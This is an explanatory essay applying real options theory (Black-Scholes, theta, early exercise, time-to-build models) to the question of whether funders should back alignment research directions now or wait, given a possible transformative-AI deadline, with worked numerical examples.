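# Waiting to fund alignment research when transformative AI may arrive soon

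## The choice between funding a research direction now and waiting

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems act as the people who build and use them intend. The UK government defines it similarly in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, as "making sure AI acts as intended". The UK AI Security Institute, in *Our priority research areas*, divides the work into two problems: how to stop an AI system from doing dangerous things even when it attempts them, and how to build systems that never attempt them.

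Philanthropists, governments and some AI companies fund alignment research, and they rarely know beforehand which directions will succeed. A funder with doubts can pay anyway or wait for better evidence. Economists have studied such choices for decades, mostly for factories and oil fields, and have often found waiting worthwhile. Unlike most factories, though, alignment research may have a deadline. Many of its funders think transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world on the scale of the industrial revolution, could arrive within years, and research that finishes after that point comes too late to help.

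### What a funder commits

A research direction here means a line of alignment work that a funder can back or decline as a unit, such as interpretability, the attempt to understand what happens inside an AI model. Large funders choose among many directions at once. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) covered 21 research areas, with roughly $40 million to spend over five months. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, starred its favorite areas, such as tests of the systems that monitor and constrain AI models. It set a high bar for others, including entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligent systems. It also warned that the list leaned toward areas its own evaluators knew, and that its priorities would probably change. A funder who expects to rank directions differently next year has a reason to hold some money back.

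Open Philanthropy expected most grants to fall between $50,000 and $5 million, with single projects typically running from six months to two years. Schmidt Sciences, in *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*, offered money for projects of one to three years. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, that fund's first round gave over £27 million to more than 60 projects, and a similar round in 2026 was unlikely. So a direction that misses one round may be delayed for reasons unrelated to evidence.

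Once the work starts, the funder can take back only part of what it has committed. It may be able to cancel future payments, but it cannot recover money already spent on salaries and computing time. The researchers could also have spent those months on other work, which some critics consider the larger loss. Braun (2026), in *Dan Braun's Shortform*, praised people who had taken risks on ambitious safety research that did not succeed. A commenter posting as Buck replied that mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a model's internal computations, had probably been bad for the field overall because of the other work its researchers would have done. This is one person's view in a short comment, but if it is even roughly right, the grant total understates the loss from a failed direction. The calendar time is lost too, though a failed project usually leaves at least trained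 people and a result that helps others avoid the same approach. The arithmetic below depends on how much of the commitment is irreversible.

### The value of being able to wait

The usual rule is to invest if the expected net value is positive, meaning that the possible benefits, each weighted by its probability, add up to more than the cost. This rule compares investing now with never investing, which leaves out the possibility that the investor could wait and invest next year.

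A real option is the ability, without the obligation, to take some action with a real project, such as building or closing a plant. The name comes from finance, where an option gives its owner the right to buy or sell an asset at a set price. The deferral option, which is the ability to fund a research direction later instead of now, matters most here. A funder exercises it by committing the money and starting the work.

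In *Real Options*, Trigeorgis explains deferral with the example of an oil company that holds a one-year lease on undeveloped land. The company can watch the oil price for a year and drill only if the price rises enough. Just before the lease runs out, the right to drill is worth the value of the project minus the outlay, or zero if the outlay is larger, because the company doesn't have to drill. If the company drills early, it loses the chance to keep watching the price before deciding. Trigeorgis counts that loss as an additional cost of the investment, so drilling early makes sense only when the expected benefits exceed the outlay by a substantial margin.

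The size of the margin depends on the case. *Real Options* (Reside, 2022) describes a project that costs 205 and currently earns 20 a year. From next year it will earn either 5 or 35 a year forever, with equal probability. At a discount rate of 10 percent, a permanent income of 20 is worth 200, so investing today loses 5. An investor who waits a year will know the income before deciding. If it is 5, the project is worth 50 and the investor does not invest. If it is 35, the project is worth 350 and the investor gains 145. The expected gain from waiting is therefore 72.5, or about 66 in today's money. A project that is not worth funding today becomes a valuable opportunity because the investor can wait and avoid the bad outcome.

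### A research direction with no deadline

Suppose a research direction costs 10 and takes three years. It has a 0.4 probability of succeeding, in which case it is worth 400. Otherwise it is worth nothing. The funder can start today, or wait one year at no charge and learn for certain whether the direction would succeed.

Funding now has an expected net value of

0.4 × 400 − 10 = 150.

Waiting has an expected net value of

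0.4 × (400 − 10) = 156.

The cost has moved inside the bracket because a funder who waits pays only when the direction is good. Waiting gains 6, which is the 10 that the funder would have spent on a bad direction multiplied by the 0.6 chance that it is bad. (The phrase "option value" can mean either the 156, the worth of the whole opportunity, or the 6 that waiting adds to it. Here the 6 is the number to watch.)

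A gain of 6 is small beside 150. In Reside's case, waiting was worth about 71 more than investing at once, because the investor faced an even chance of losing 155. Here the funder can lose at most 10. The gain from waiting doesn't depend on the value of success. Raising that value from 400 to 4,000 makes both options far more attractive, but waiting is still better by exactly 6. Funders should therefore be suspicious of general appeals to the value of waiting. When a grant is small relative to the value of success, even perfect information adds little, because it can save no more than the grant itself.

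Waiting gains something only if the information could change the decision and the commitment is costly to undo. Suppose a bad direction were still worth 20 instead of nothing. The funder would pay 10 for it either way, so starting today and waiting a year would both have an expected net value of 162. Now suppose a bad direction is worth nothing, but the funder could start today and recover the whole 10 on discovering that the direction was bad. Starting today would then be worth 156, the same as waiting. If the funder could recover only half, waiting would gain 3.

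The first of these conditions can fail even when a planner is very unsure about the technology. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an AI company that divides its computing power among safety research, research that makes its models more capable, and paying customers. A regulator sets the shares, possibly before anyone knows how productive safety research will be. Among the fixed divisions that Gan tests, the regulator loses little by committing before it knows, as long as safety research does not also make the models more capable. When it does, the uncertainty affects which divisions are feasible, and learning how productive the research is becomes more valuable. The result comes from simulations built on assumed risks, and it concerns shares of computing power rather than a choice among grants.

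The example leaves out several things, and most of these omissions make waiting look better than it is. It assumes a perfect signal, but evidence about research is almost never perfect. It also applies no discounting, so a benefit that arrives a year later counts in full. A discount rate of only 4 percent would reduce the value of waiting from 156 to 150, the same as funding now. The example measures benefits in the same unit as money, so "worth 400" means the funder values success as highly as 400 spent on its next best use. Nobody has a reliable way to measure that, and people who agree about the science could easily put the number at 40 or at 40,000.

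The calculation also assumes that nothing is lost by waiting a year, but the researchers may take other jobs and the money may lose value. Chen (2026) points out in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that much of the funding for AI safety depends on the fortunes of AI companies, and asks how likely those companies are to lose about 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter cited a 10 percent estimate from the AI model Claude but would have guessed higher. If there is even a 5 percent chance that the funder can no longer pay after a year, waiting is worth 0.95 × 156, or about 148, which is less than funding now. Another commenter reasonably objected that a crash might coincide with slower AI progress, which would make a grant for safety research worth much less anyway. The calculation therefore mainly shows that waiting's advantage of 6 is small enough for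 a slight risk to erase it.

### What a deadline changes

Resolution writes in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that superintelligence might arrive in the next few years. Forecasts differ widely, but suppose that it arrives at some date and that research finished after that date is worthless. This deadline then affects the value of waiting in two ways, which are easy to confuse.

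One effect of a short timeline is that evidence has fewer months to arrive before the funder has to choose. Let *r* be the chance that the funder learns the truth during the wait, and suppose that a funder who doesn't learn it still has today's odds and funds the direction anyway. Waiting is then worth 150 + 6*r*. This is 156, as before, when there is plenty of time and *r* is 1, and it falls toward 150 as the time shrinks and *r* approaches 0. It cannot fall below 150, because a funder who has learned nothing is no worse informed than at the beginning.

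The other, the cost of delay, is the benefit lost because research starts later, and it has no such floor. If starting a year later reduces the value of success from 400 to 385, waiting is worth 0.4 × (385 − 10) = 150, no better than funding now. If the value drops to 300, waiting is worth 116. If the work misses the deadline, waiting is worth nothing, however much the funder has learned. In this example, lost learning time can take away at most 6 of waiting's value of 156, while the cost of delay can take away all of it.

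Starting research late can do harm even if the research is finished by the deadline. In Gan's model, safety knowledge reduces all later dangers, so acquiring it earlier provides protection for longer. How much this matters for a given research direction depends on whether AI developers would use early or partial results, and many research plans are vague about this.

The two effects can also combine to make waiting useless. Suppose that transformative AI will certainly arrive in three and a half years and that the research takes three. Research that starts today finishes with six months to spare. A funder who waits the full year learns whether the direction is good, but the research then finishes six months too late. A funder who waits only six months could still finish in time, but won't yet know whether the direction is good. The formula that finance uses to price options measures time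 decay, the loss in an option's value as its expiry date nears. Time decay is closer to lost learning time than to the loss from starting late, so someone who borrows the idea without noticing this will tend to underestimate the loss from starting late.

Instead of funding a research direction in full or waiting, a funder can pay for a first part of the work, look at the results, and then decide on the rest. This is called staged funding, and the review between stages is called a gate. Trigeorgis treats the money spent on each stage as the price of an option on the next, since a company that pays for exploration acquires the choice of whether to build. Staging is especially appealing in research because some doubts clear up only when somebody does the work. An oil company can learn the price of oil from a newspaper, but a funder who declines a new research direction may learn nothing about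 it in a year if everyone else has declined it too.

Actual grants can mix these courses. Resolution's $160 million grant has a firm base of $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the organization needs. About a third of the money therefore depends on the organization's growth, but not on whether its research succeeds. Coefficient Giving also moved fast, confirming the grant six weeks after the first conversation. A funder with a deadline has to compare all three courses by how much they would spend on a direction that turns out badly and how late they would deliver the results of one that turns out well.

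## How finance measures time decay, and where research differs

Options traders measure time decay with a number called theta. Some of the theory behind theta also applies to research grants that have a deadline, including a result that people who borrow the idea often miss.

### What a call option is worth

A call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price, the strike, until an expiry date. If the strike is 100 and the share trades at 130 on the last day, the owner buys it for 100 and gains 30. If the share trades at 70, the owner lets the option lapse and loses only what the option cost. The owner can exercise a "European" option only on the last day, but an "American" option at any time before then. A funder's deferral option is an American option, since the funder can start whenever it likes.

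Before the last day, an option is usually worth more than immediate exercise would bring, because the share may still rise and the owner does not have to buy if it falls. Black and Scholes (1973), in *The Pricing of Options and Corporate Liabilities*, worked out how much more. They imagined an investor who buys a share and sells just enough options against it for small price movements to cancel out. In their illustration the share costs $15, the option costs $5, and the option gains or loses 50 cents for each dollar the share moves. An investor who buys one share and sells two options has $5 tied up, and a small move in the share barely affects it. If the investor keeps adjusting the number of options, the position carries no risk, so it should earn the same interest as a safe loan. Only one option price makes that true:

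C = S × N(d₁) − K × e^(−rT) × N(d₂)

d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2) × T] / (σ√T)

d₂ = d₁ − σ√T

Here C is the value of the call, S the share price today, K the strike, T the number of years left and r the yearly interest rate on a safe loan. The volatility σ measures how widely the share's yearly return tends to vary. N(x) is the probability that a random draw from the standard bell curve falls below x, ln is the natural logarithm, and e is about 2.718. The formula assumes that interest and volatility stay constant, that the share pays no dividends, that trading is free and that the price never jumps.

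Theta is the rate at which C changes as time passes while everything else, including the share price, stays the same. With zero interest it is

Θ = −S × n(d₁) × σ / (2√T),

where n is the height of the bell curve. The table gives the value of a call with a strike of 100, a volatility of 40 percent and zero interest, for three different share prices.

| Time left | Share at 50 | Share at 100 | Share at 200 |
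|---|---|---|---|
| Four years | 5.8 | 31.1 | 111.5 |
| One year | 0.5 | 15.9 | 100.9 |
| Three months | 0.0 | 8.0 | 100.0 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 100 |

In the middle column the share price equals the strike, and traders call the option "at the money". The option takes three years to lose the first half of its value, then only nine months to lose half of what remains. Theta is a loss of 3.7 a year with four years left, 7.8 with one year left and 15.9 with three months left. A share's ups and downs partly cancel, so its price typically moves only twice as far in four years as in one. An at-the-money option's value is roughly proportional to that typical move, which grows with the square root of the time left. The value therefore falls slowly at first and faster near expiry.

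The outer columns show a different pattern. With the share at 50, the option is far out of the money, because the price has to double before exercise pays anything. The option loses most of its value in the first three years and has almost none left by the last year. With the share at 200, the option is far in the money, and its owner will almost certainly exercise it. Exercising it today would bring 100, so with four years left only 11.5 of the option's value depends on time. That 11.5 is the value of protection against a fall below 100, and nearly all of it is gone a year before expiry.

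The common warning that the value of waiting falls fastest just before the deadline applies to research directions whose expected benefit is close to their cost. It doesn't apply to the running example, whose expected benefit is 160, or 16 times its cost. That puts it so far in the money that waiting could gain only 6 to begin with.

### Why decay is no reason to exercise early

*Theory of Rational Option Pricing* (Merton, 1973) shows that time decay alone never justifies exercising a call option early if the share pays no dividend. An owner who watches such an option fall from 31.1 to 15.9 would be making a mistake to exercise it just to avoid further loss.

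Suppose a share trades at 130, and a call option on it has a strike price of 100 and a year left, with interest at zero. An owner who exercises the option and sells the share gets 30. Alternatively, the owner can keep the option, borrow a share and sell it for 130, promising to return a share in a year. If the price is then 170, the owner uses the option to buy a share for 100, returns it and keeps 30. If the price is 60, the owner buys a share in the market, returns it and keeps 70. Waiting therefore brings at least 30 in every case. If interest is positive, the owner also earns a year's interest before paying the 100. An owner who wants out now does better to sell the option, which is worth 36.9 by the Black-Scholes formula, 6.9 more than exercising it would bring.

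This is consistent with theta, because theta measures the decay in an option's value when the share price stands still. When the price moves, the option gains more from a large rise than it loses from an equally large fall. If interest is zero and the share's average price change is zero, these gains exactly offset the decay. The option is worth 31.1 today, and its average value in three years, across all the prices the share might reach, is also 31.1.

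*Early Option Exercise* (Jensen and Pedersen, 2016) counted 1.8 billion contracts on non-dividend-paying shares that investors exercised early between 2003 and 2010, with a total exercise value of $36.3 billion. Some of these exercises were probably mistakes, but professional market makers also exercised early, and most cases fit a model in which holding the option costs money. For example, the owner may have to pay a fee to borrow the share or tie up scarce capital. In the model, high trading costs alone did not justify early exercise. Merton's rule therefore fails when waiting itself causes a loss, and a research funder should look for that exception.

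For a funder, the result means that a shorter timeline does not by itself favor starting now. For the same reason, lost learning time alone could not push the value of waiting below 150 in the running example. Starting early is better only if waiting also loses something other than learning time.

### The dividend on a research direction

An investor who waits to exercise an option to buy ordinary shares misses any dividends paid in the meantime, because a company pays dividends only to people who own its shares. When the company pays out cash, the share price drops by about that amount.

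Suppose the share in the last example is about to pay a dividend of 20. Exercising today still brings 30, because the owner gets the share with the dividend attached. If the owner waits, the share drops to 110 and the option is worth only 22.1, so exercising is better. With a dividend of 2, the share drops to 128 and the option is worth 35.3, so waiting is better. As the textbook chapter *American Options* explains, the owner of a call on a share with occasional dividends should exercise early only right before a payment, and only if the dividend is large compared with the strike, expiry is fairly close and the share price is high enough.

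Trigeorgis matches the parts of a call option with those of a real project. The share price corresponds to the value of the project's expected income, the strike price to the investment cost, and the time to expiry to the time until the opportunity disappears. His list omits dividends, which correspond to what is lost by delaying the project. This omission is serious for research with a deadline.

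*The Option to Delay and Valuation Implications*, a textbook chapter on valuing companies, estimates the cost of delay with a simple method. A firm with a 20-year patent loses one of its 20 protected years by waiting a year, so the chapter sets the cost at 1/20, or 5 percent. The cost rises to 1/19 in the second year, 1/18 in the third, and so on. The chapter applies this method to a mobile email service that costs $50 million to launch and would earn $10 million a year for the five years before competitors arrive. That income is worth $33.5 million today, so launching now would lose money. The right to launch later is worth about $1.0 million when each year of delay costs 20 percent. With the same inputs and no cost of delay, the Black-Scholes formula gives about $10.5 million. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference because it assumes the firm waits the full five years, but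 leaving out the cost of delay still causes a sizable error.

The same estimate fits a research direction if its results would do equal good in each year between their completion and transformative AI. Let *n* be the number of those years if the funder starts today. Waiting a year in the running example then has an expected net value of

0.4 × (400 × (1 − 1/n) − 10) = 156 − 160/n.

Funding now is worth 150. If the results would be useful for five years (*n* = 5), waiting is worth 124. Waiting is better only if *n* is at least 27. Few people who worry about short timelines expect 27 years of use from anything they fund this year, so under these assumptions the funder should start now, even though it would learn everything by waiting a year.

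The benefits of alignment research may not be steady, however. Some research might matter only when developers train or release a transformative system, so finishing it two years early would gain nothing. Such research resembles a share that pays no dividend for years and then pays out its entire value in one day. The funder should wait until just before that day, which for research means the last date on which the work could still finish in time. Two funders who agree on the timeline, the price and the odds could therefore disagree about when to start if only one of them expects developers to use early results.

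### How far benefits must exceed costs

When waiting brings information but loses benefits, a funder needs to know how good a research direction must be to justify funding it now. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, working paper 1982, journal article 1986) gives a rule for opportunities that never expire. Its opening example is a canal through the Everglades, which a government can always build later but cannot undo once it is built.

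Let V be the value of the project if it starts today, and I its cost. V drifts up and down at random, as a share price does. The investor chooses a level V* and invests when V first reaches it. This yields V* − I, but at some later time, so the investor has to discount it. One unit of money received when V reaches V* is worth (V/V*)^β today, so the opportunity is worth

(V* − I) × (V/V*)^β.

A higher V* means a larger gain that comes later. The best compromise, which Dixit and Pindyck also give in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*, is

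V* = I × β/(β − 1),

where β is the larger solution of

½σ²β(β − 1) + (ρ − δ)β − ρ = 0.

In this equation, ρ is the yearly discount rate and δ is the yearly cost of delay as a share of V. Since β/(β − 1) is greater than 1, the investor should delay some profitable projects. McDonald and Siegel point out that when V is not expected to grow or shrink and σ² equals the discount rate, β is 2 and benefits must be twice the cost. With a discount rate of 2 percent, the volatility in this case is about 14 percent, which is less than the stock market's.

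The next table uses a volatility of 40 percent and a discount rate of 5 percent.

| Yearly cost of delay | Benefits needed per unit of cost |
|---|---|
| 0 percent | No level is high enough |
| 1 percent | 13.6 |
| 5 percent | 3.3 |
| 20 percent | 1.5 |
| 50 percent | 1.2 |

The first row repeats Merton's result that if nothing is lost by waiting and the option lasts forever, the investor never has a reason to exercise it. By the last row, the investor comes close to funding whatever has positive net value. Real options are famous in large part because of cases near the middle of the table, where the required margin is large, but a funder who expects transformative AI within a few years is probably nearer the bottom.

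An expiry date lowers the threshold further. On the last day the investor can no longer wait, so any project worth more than its cost should go ahead. McDonald and Siegel find the earlier thresholds by working backward from that day. No exact formula exists, but the quadratic approximation that *American Options* describes gives good estimates. With a cost of 100 and a yearly cost of delay of 20 percent, the threshold is 148 if the opportunity never expires, about 135 with one year left, about 125 with three months left, and 100 at expiry. A research direction worth 130 should therefore wait if the funder has a year left to decide, but go ahead if only three months remain.

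*American Options* shows that the threshold falls smoothly to the cost of 100 only if the dividend rate is at least the interest rate. In the final days before expiry, an investor who waits gives up some of the project's benefit (the dividend) and earns interest on the unspent money. If the interest is larger, waiting is still better for projects worth only slightly more than they cost, so the threshold stays above 100 until the last moment. Alignment research almost certainly meets the condition near a deadline, since a month's delay could then lose far more than a month's interest would earn.

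### What changes when the asset is research

A research direction loses value as its deadline nears, whereas a share doesn't lose value just because an option on it is about to expire. Theta holds the underlying value fixed, so it leaves out this loss. The at-the-money call with a year left is worth 15.9. If nine months pass and the share stays at 100, the call is worth 8.0. If the share instead falls to 75 over those nine months, the call is worth 0.6, and theta accounts for only about half of the drop from 15.9.

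Rötzer (2015), in *Now Or Never*, examines a research project with this feature. A firm receives 3,000 if it finishes within 20 units of time and nothing otherwise. It can put at most 500 per unit of time into progress, and its estimate of the remaining cost keeps changing. With all 20 units left, the firm starts full-scale work only if the expected remaining cost is below about 1,934. As the deadline approaches, this threshold rises to 2,361, so the payoff the firm requires falls from 1.55 to 1.27 times the expected cost. The threshold then drops quickly because too little time remains to do the work, although the firm will still start some projects that can finish in time only if the cost turns out lower than expected. Rötzer's explanation is that the value of waiting decays faster than the value of the project.

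The threshold for funding research therefore falls as the deadline approaches, but only while the work can still finish in time. A funder who keeps lowering its standards until transformative AI arrives, as the owner of a share option should until expiry, will end up paying for research that nobody can use. Rötzer's numbers come from one invented project, in which the firm keeps learning about the cost while spending only 5 per unit of time on upkeep. A funder who declines a new research direction may not have that advantage.

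Unlike an option contract, which states its expiry date, alignment research has a deadline that nobody knows. McDonald and Siegel consider a project whose value could drop to zero at any moment, and show that a constant yearly risk of such a drop acts like an increase in the discount rate. A greater risk that transformative AI arrives early therefore still lowers the threshold for funding, but the funder can't plan to wait until the last safe day without knowing which day that is.

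News about research also tends to arrive in large, infrequent pieces. The Black-Scholes model assumes that information arrives continuously, which produces the smooth square-root curve. A funder may hear nothing for eight months and then read a paper that settles the question. Dias and Rocha (1999), in *Petroleum Concessions with Extendible Options Using Mean Reversion with Jumps*, model oil prices in a similar way, with ordinary news moving the price gradually and abnormal news making it jump. The running example is an extreme case because all its information arrives at the end of the year. In that year the expected benefit goes from 160 to either 400 or zero, a spread of about 122 percent, compared with 40 percent in the tables above. This is why a perfect signal can justify waiting in the running example at a cost of delay of 3 percent, while under the assumptions of the threshold table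 the funder should start at once even at 1 percent.

Theta is a poor guide when news arrives in lumps. Waiting eleven months for a result that takes twelve gains nothing, and moving the deadline from just after the result to just before it destroys the whole gain at once. Merton's result still holds, because its proof compares what the owner has at the end and assumes nothing about how the price got there. The funder can also use a simpler test than the smooth curve. In the running example, waiting for the decisive result is worthwhile if the delay loses less than 3.75 percent of the expected benefit, since 3.75 percent of 160 is the 6 that the funder hopes to save. If the result is due in four months, the funder could tolerate losing benefits at about 11 percent a year. The date of the next informative result is therefore more useful to know than the field's volatility, and easier to find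 out. Nobody trades shares in research directions, so no market price can correct a funder's guesses about value and volatility, but comparing starting with waiting doesn't require a market price.

Finally, the theory assumes that the opportunity belongs to one investor. *The Option to Delay and Valuation Implications* argues that the right to wait loses value as it becomes easier for competitors to enter, and McDonald and Siegel describe an innovator whose profits last only until others copy the product. These firms lose when a rival enters, so the threat of entry is a reason to invest sooner. A funder that cares only about the outcome should take nearly the opposite view, because if somebody else pays for the same work, the world still benefits and the funder keeps its money.

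In the earlier case, a year's delay cuts the value of success to 300, so waiting is worth 116 if nobody else acts. If another funder starts the same work today, the first funder gets an expected benefit of 160 and pays nothing. Funding now is worth 150, so waiting is better only if the chance of the other funder starting is above 77 percent. A vague hope that someone will step in is not enough to justify waiting, so the argument for haste mostly holds. But if two funders each thought the other was 80 percent likely to start, both would wait, and the work would start a year late. They could avoid this by telling each other what they plan to fund.

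## Research lead time and the last useful start date

Delaying a research direction by a year may make no difference or may make its results too late to use, depending on how long the work takes. The lead time is the time from first funding to results that AI developers can use. The last useful start date is the deadline for those results minus the lead time. Funders can defer the work only until that date, which may be years before transformative AI arrives.

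Funders can easily set the last useful start date too late if they count only the time the research takes. Suppose the deadline is four and a half years away. The grantee needs six months to hire a team, the research takes three years, and developers need another six months to build the results into their systems. The lead time is four years, so the funder has six months to decide, rather than the 18 months left after subtracting only the research time. Waiting a year for better evidence would mean missing the deadline.

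Rötzer derives a similar rule for a firm that knows in advance what its project will cost. The firm should start only if the project is worthwhile and there is time to spend the whole remaining cost before the deadline. At the firm's maximum spending rate of 500 per unit of time, a project with a remaining cost of 2,000 has to start at least four units before the deadline. Having more money wouldn't help, because the limit is on how fast the firm can usefully spend it.

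### The running example with a fixed deadline

Suppose everyone knows the deadline, the lead time in the running example is exactly three years, and late results are worth nothing. The table gives the expected net value of each choice.

| Time until the deadline | Start now | Wait a year, then decide |
|---|---|---|
| Four years or more | 150 | 156 |
| At least three years but less than four | 150 | 0 |
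| Less than three years | −10 | 0 |

In the middle row, a funder who waits finds out too late to act. In the bottom row, the funder should turn down the research direction because starting it would waste the grant.

A change in the forecast can therefore matter a great deal or not at all. If the deadline moves from ten years away to five, the funder can still wait a year without losing anything. If it moves from just over four years to just under, a funder who starts at once loses only the 6 that waiting would have gained, while one who waits anyway loses the whole opportunity. If it moves from just over three years to just under, the 150 is lost whatever the funder does. When the deadline is about four years away, starting too early therefore loses much less than starting too late.

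### When unfinished work still has value

Research usually has some value before it is finished. A team that planned three years of work on detecting deception in AI models may have a rough but usable detector after two. Suppose, then, that the value of work on a good direction is proportional to the time completed by the deadline, reaching the full 400 at three years. The funder still pays the full 10, and a bad direction is still worth nothing.

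| Years until the deadline | Start now, all or nothing | Wait a year, all or nothing | Start now, proportional | Wait a year, proportional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 150 | 156 | 150 | 156 |
| 3.5 | 150 | 0 | 150 | 129 |
| 3 | 150 | 0 | 150 | 103 |
| 2 | −10 | 0 | 97 | 49 |
| 1 | −10 | 0 | 43 | 0 |

With partial payoffs, delay reduces the benefit gradually instead of eliminating it all at once. Each month of work the team loses before the deadline removes one thirty-sixth of the value of success, or about 4.4 of the expected benefit of 160. Waiting a year gains 6, which offsets about six weeks of lost work. Partial payoffs therefore greatly reduce the potential loss from waiting, but waiting is still the better choice only if at least 3.9 years remain, compared with four years when the payoff is all or nothing.

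Partial results matter far more to a funder who is already late. If they count in proportion to the share of the project completed, starting with two years left is worth 97 instead of −10. But this proportional rule also makes the direction worth starting until about ten weeks before the deadline, which is hard to believe of a three-year project, because early work often consists of hiring people and building tools that are useless until later work is done. If value instead rises with the square of the share completed, so that half-finished work is worth only a quarter of the full value, starting is worth 61 with two years left and only 8 with one. A funder considering a late start should therefore ask applicants what developers could use after the first year.

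If each year of delay reduces a research direction's value by the same percentage, as McDonald and Siegel assume, the direction has no last useful start date. Its value keeps falling until the direction is no longer worth its cost.

### Why a long lead time can favor an early start

Economists have studied building time since the 1980s, and their results conflict less than they first seem to. Jeon and Nishihara (2025), in *Certainty equivalent and uncertainty premium of time-to-build*, count Majd and Pindyck (1987) among the first such studies. In Majd and Pindyck's model, a firm can invest only up to a maximum rate and earns nothing until it finishes the project. A lower maximum rate delays the income, so the firm waits for a more valuable project before it starts. A long building time is therefore a reason to delay in this model.

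Research also has a spending limit, since a small team can absorb only so much money in a year. But the advice to wait doesn't apply near a deadline. The firm in Majd and Pindyck's model can start late, finish late and still collect its income, while a funder gets nothing if the research finishes after transformative AI arrives. The firm in Rötzer's model does face a deadline, and it is most willing to start about 5.2 units of time beforehand. That is roughly how long it would take, at full speed, to finish the most expensive project that would be worth doing if there were no uncertainty.

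Bar-Ilan and Strange (1996) found that uncertainty, which usually delays investment, can hasten it when a project takes time to build. Suppose a copper mine takes five years to build and will then be worth either 60 or 140, with equal probability, for an average of 100. Now suppose copper prices become more volatile, so that the mine will be worth either 260 or −60. The average is still 100, but an owner who can close a losing mine gets either 260 or nothing, which averages 130. Volatility has made it more valuable to have a mine ready. An owner who waits for a high price before starting won't sell any copper for five years, and by then the price may have fallen. If mines took no time to build, the owner could wait for the high price and miss almost nothing.

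Jeon (2024), in *Time-to-Build, Regulation, and Investment*, points out that this result relies on the firm's ability to abandon the project, which lets it avoid the worst outcomes. A weaker version of the result appears even without abandonment. Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello (2000), in *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice*, model an electric utility whose plants last forever and which pays a penalty whenever it cannot meet demand. More uncertainty about demand makes the utility invest later if plants take one year to build, but slightly earlier, and in smaller plants, if they take eight. With the eight-year build, the plan as a whole also responds much less to uncertainty.

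Maoz (2008), in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, modifies Bar-Ilan and Strange's model so that it has an exact solution. With a short enough lag, uncertainty always discourages investment. With a long enough lag, the relationship follows an inverse U. *Lags, Convexity and the Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, a working paper with the same three results, places the inverse U in the profit level that triggers investment. As uncertainty grows, the firm at first demands higher profits before it will invest, and beyond some point it accepts lower ones, so it is least willing to invest when uncertainty is moderate. The longer the lag, the wider the range in which more uncertainty brings investment forward.

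Copper mines provide some evidence for this. In *Investment and Uncertainty With Time to Build*, Marmer and Slade (2018) used historical opening dates of US mines to test how uncertainty affects large projects with long construction lags. According to Jeon's summary, they found in simpler estimates that more uncertainty encouraged investment, but the relationship was nonlinear when they fitted Bar-Ilan and Strange's model to the data. The reversal therefore seems to occur in at least one industry, though this doesn't establish a general law.

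Only part of the mechanism applies to alignment research. Developers can ignore a method that turns out to be useless, and a funder can often cancel later payments, so the worst outcomes are limited in much the way the theory requires. Having several methods ready is also worth more if nobody knows what kind of AI system developers will be building in three years. But a deadline is a simpler reason to start early, and it applies even without uncertainty. With three and a half years left, a funder who was certain that the direction would succeed would still have to start now. A funder who misses the deadline won't get another, unlike a mine owner who misses a period of high prices and may see more of them.

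### When the lead time is uncertain

The models above fix the building time and vary demand or prices. Jeon and Nishihara do the opposite, and show that if two projects have the same average building time, a firm should invest sooner in the one whose building time is less certain. The reason is discounting. If each year of delay reduces a project's value by about 5 percent, a project that takes exactly three years keeps 86.1 percent of its value. A project that takes either one year or five, with equal probability, keeps 86.5 percent on average, because finishing two years early adds slightly more value than finishing two years late removes. It is worth as much as a project that is certain to take 2.9 years.

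This gain of about five weeks is negligible compared with the effect of a deadline, which Jeon and Nishihara's model does not include. Under the all-or-nothing payoff, with a deadline three and a half years away, starting the running example now is worth 150 if the work takes exactly three years. If the work is equally likely to take one year or five, starting is worth only 70, because it has an even chance of missing the deadline. With two and a half years left, work that takes exactly three years is not worth starting, but work that is equally likely to take one year or five is still worth 70. Uncertainty about the lead time therefore lowers the value of starting a direction that would otherwise finish on time and raises it for one that would otherwise be late.

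Uncertainty about the lead time also makes the last useful start date less sharp. If the lead time is equally likely to be any length from one to five years, and the deadline is three and a half years away, starting now has a 62.5 percent chance of finishing in time and is worth 90. After a year's wait the chance is 37.5 percent, and waiting is worth 56. Each month of delay lowers the chance of finishing in time by about two percentage points. The value therefore falls gradually, as it does under the proportional payoff, even though unfinished work is worth nothing here.

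Actual lead times probably have a long tail of slow projects. Jeon and Nishihara write that measured building times tend to follow this pattern, and they cite Olkiluoto 3, a Finnish nuclear reactor that was due to take four years and took 17. A reactor is an extreme case and not much like a research project, but a research plan usually assumes that things will go fairly well. A funder who treats the plan's three years as the average will therefore tend to set the last useful start date too late.

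### Which delays money can shorten

A funder who has waited too long may be able to catch up by spending more, depending on how much of the lead time consists of steps that must happen in order. Suppose the three years in the running example consist of six months of hiring, four successive six-month rounds of experiments, and six months for developers to adopt the results. More researchers and computing power would let the team run more experiments at once within each round. If that halved the length of every round, the lead time would fall to two years. But the team would still need the results of each round to design the next, and hiring and adoption would take a year even if the experiments took no time.

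When money can buy speed, it can rescue the option to wait. With three and a half years left, the funder could wait a year, learn whether the direction is good, and then pay extra to finish in two years. If the extra cost is *c*, this is worth

0.4 × (400 − 10 − c) = 156 − 0.4c.

That is more than 150 as long as *c* is less than 15. The funder could pay anything under 25 for work that normally costs 10 and still do better than by starting now, because it pays the higher price only for a direction it knows is good. If no amount of money can save six months, waiting is worth nothing.

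A cheaper approach is to carry out some steps while waiting for the evidence. Jeon models a firm that faces both construction time and a temporary ban on selling its product. If the firm knows how long each will last, and the ban ends before construction would, the ban doesn't affect its decision because the two delays run at the same time. A research funder could similarly pay for hiring during the year of waiting. If this costs 1 and saves six months of hiring later, the funder would learn whether the direction is good with three and a half years left, which is just enough time to finish. The opportunity would then be worth 155 after that cost, instead of 150. Preparation is worthwhile at any cost below 6, provided that it saves the full six months. It works best for things that would be useful in other directions too, such as general research engineers or computing power, since the direction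 has a 0.6 chance of being bad.

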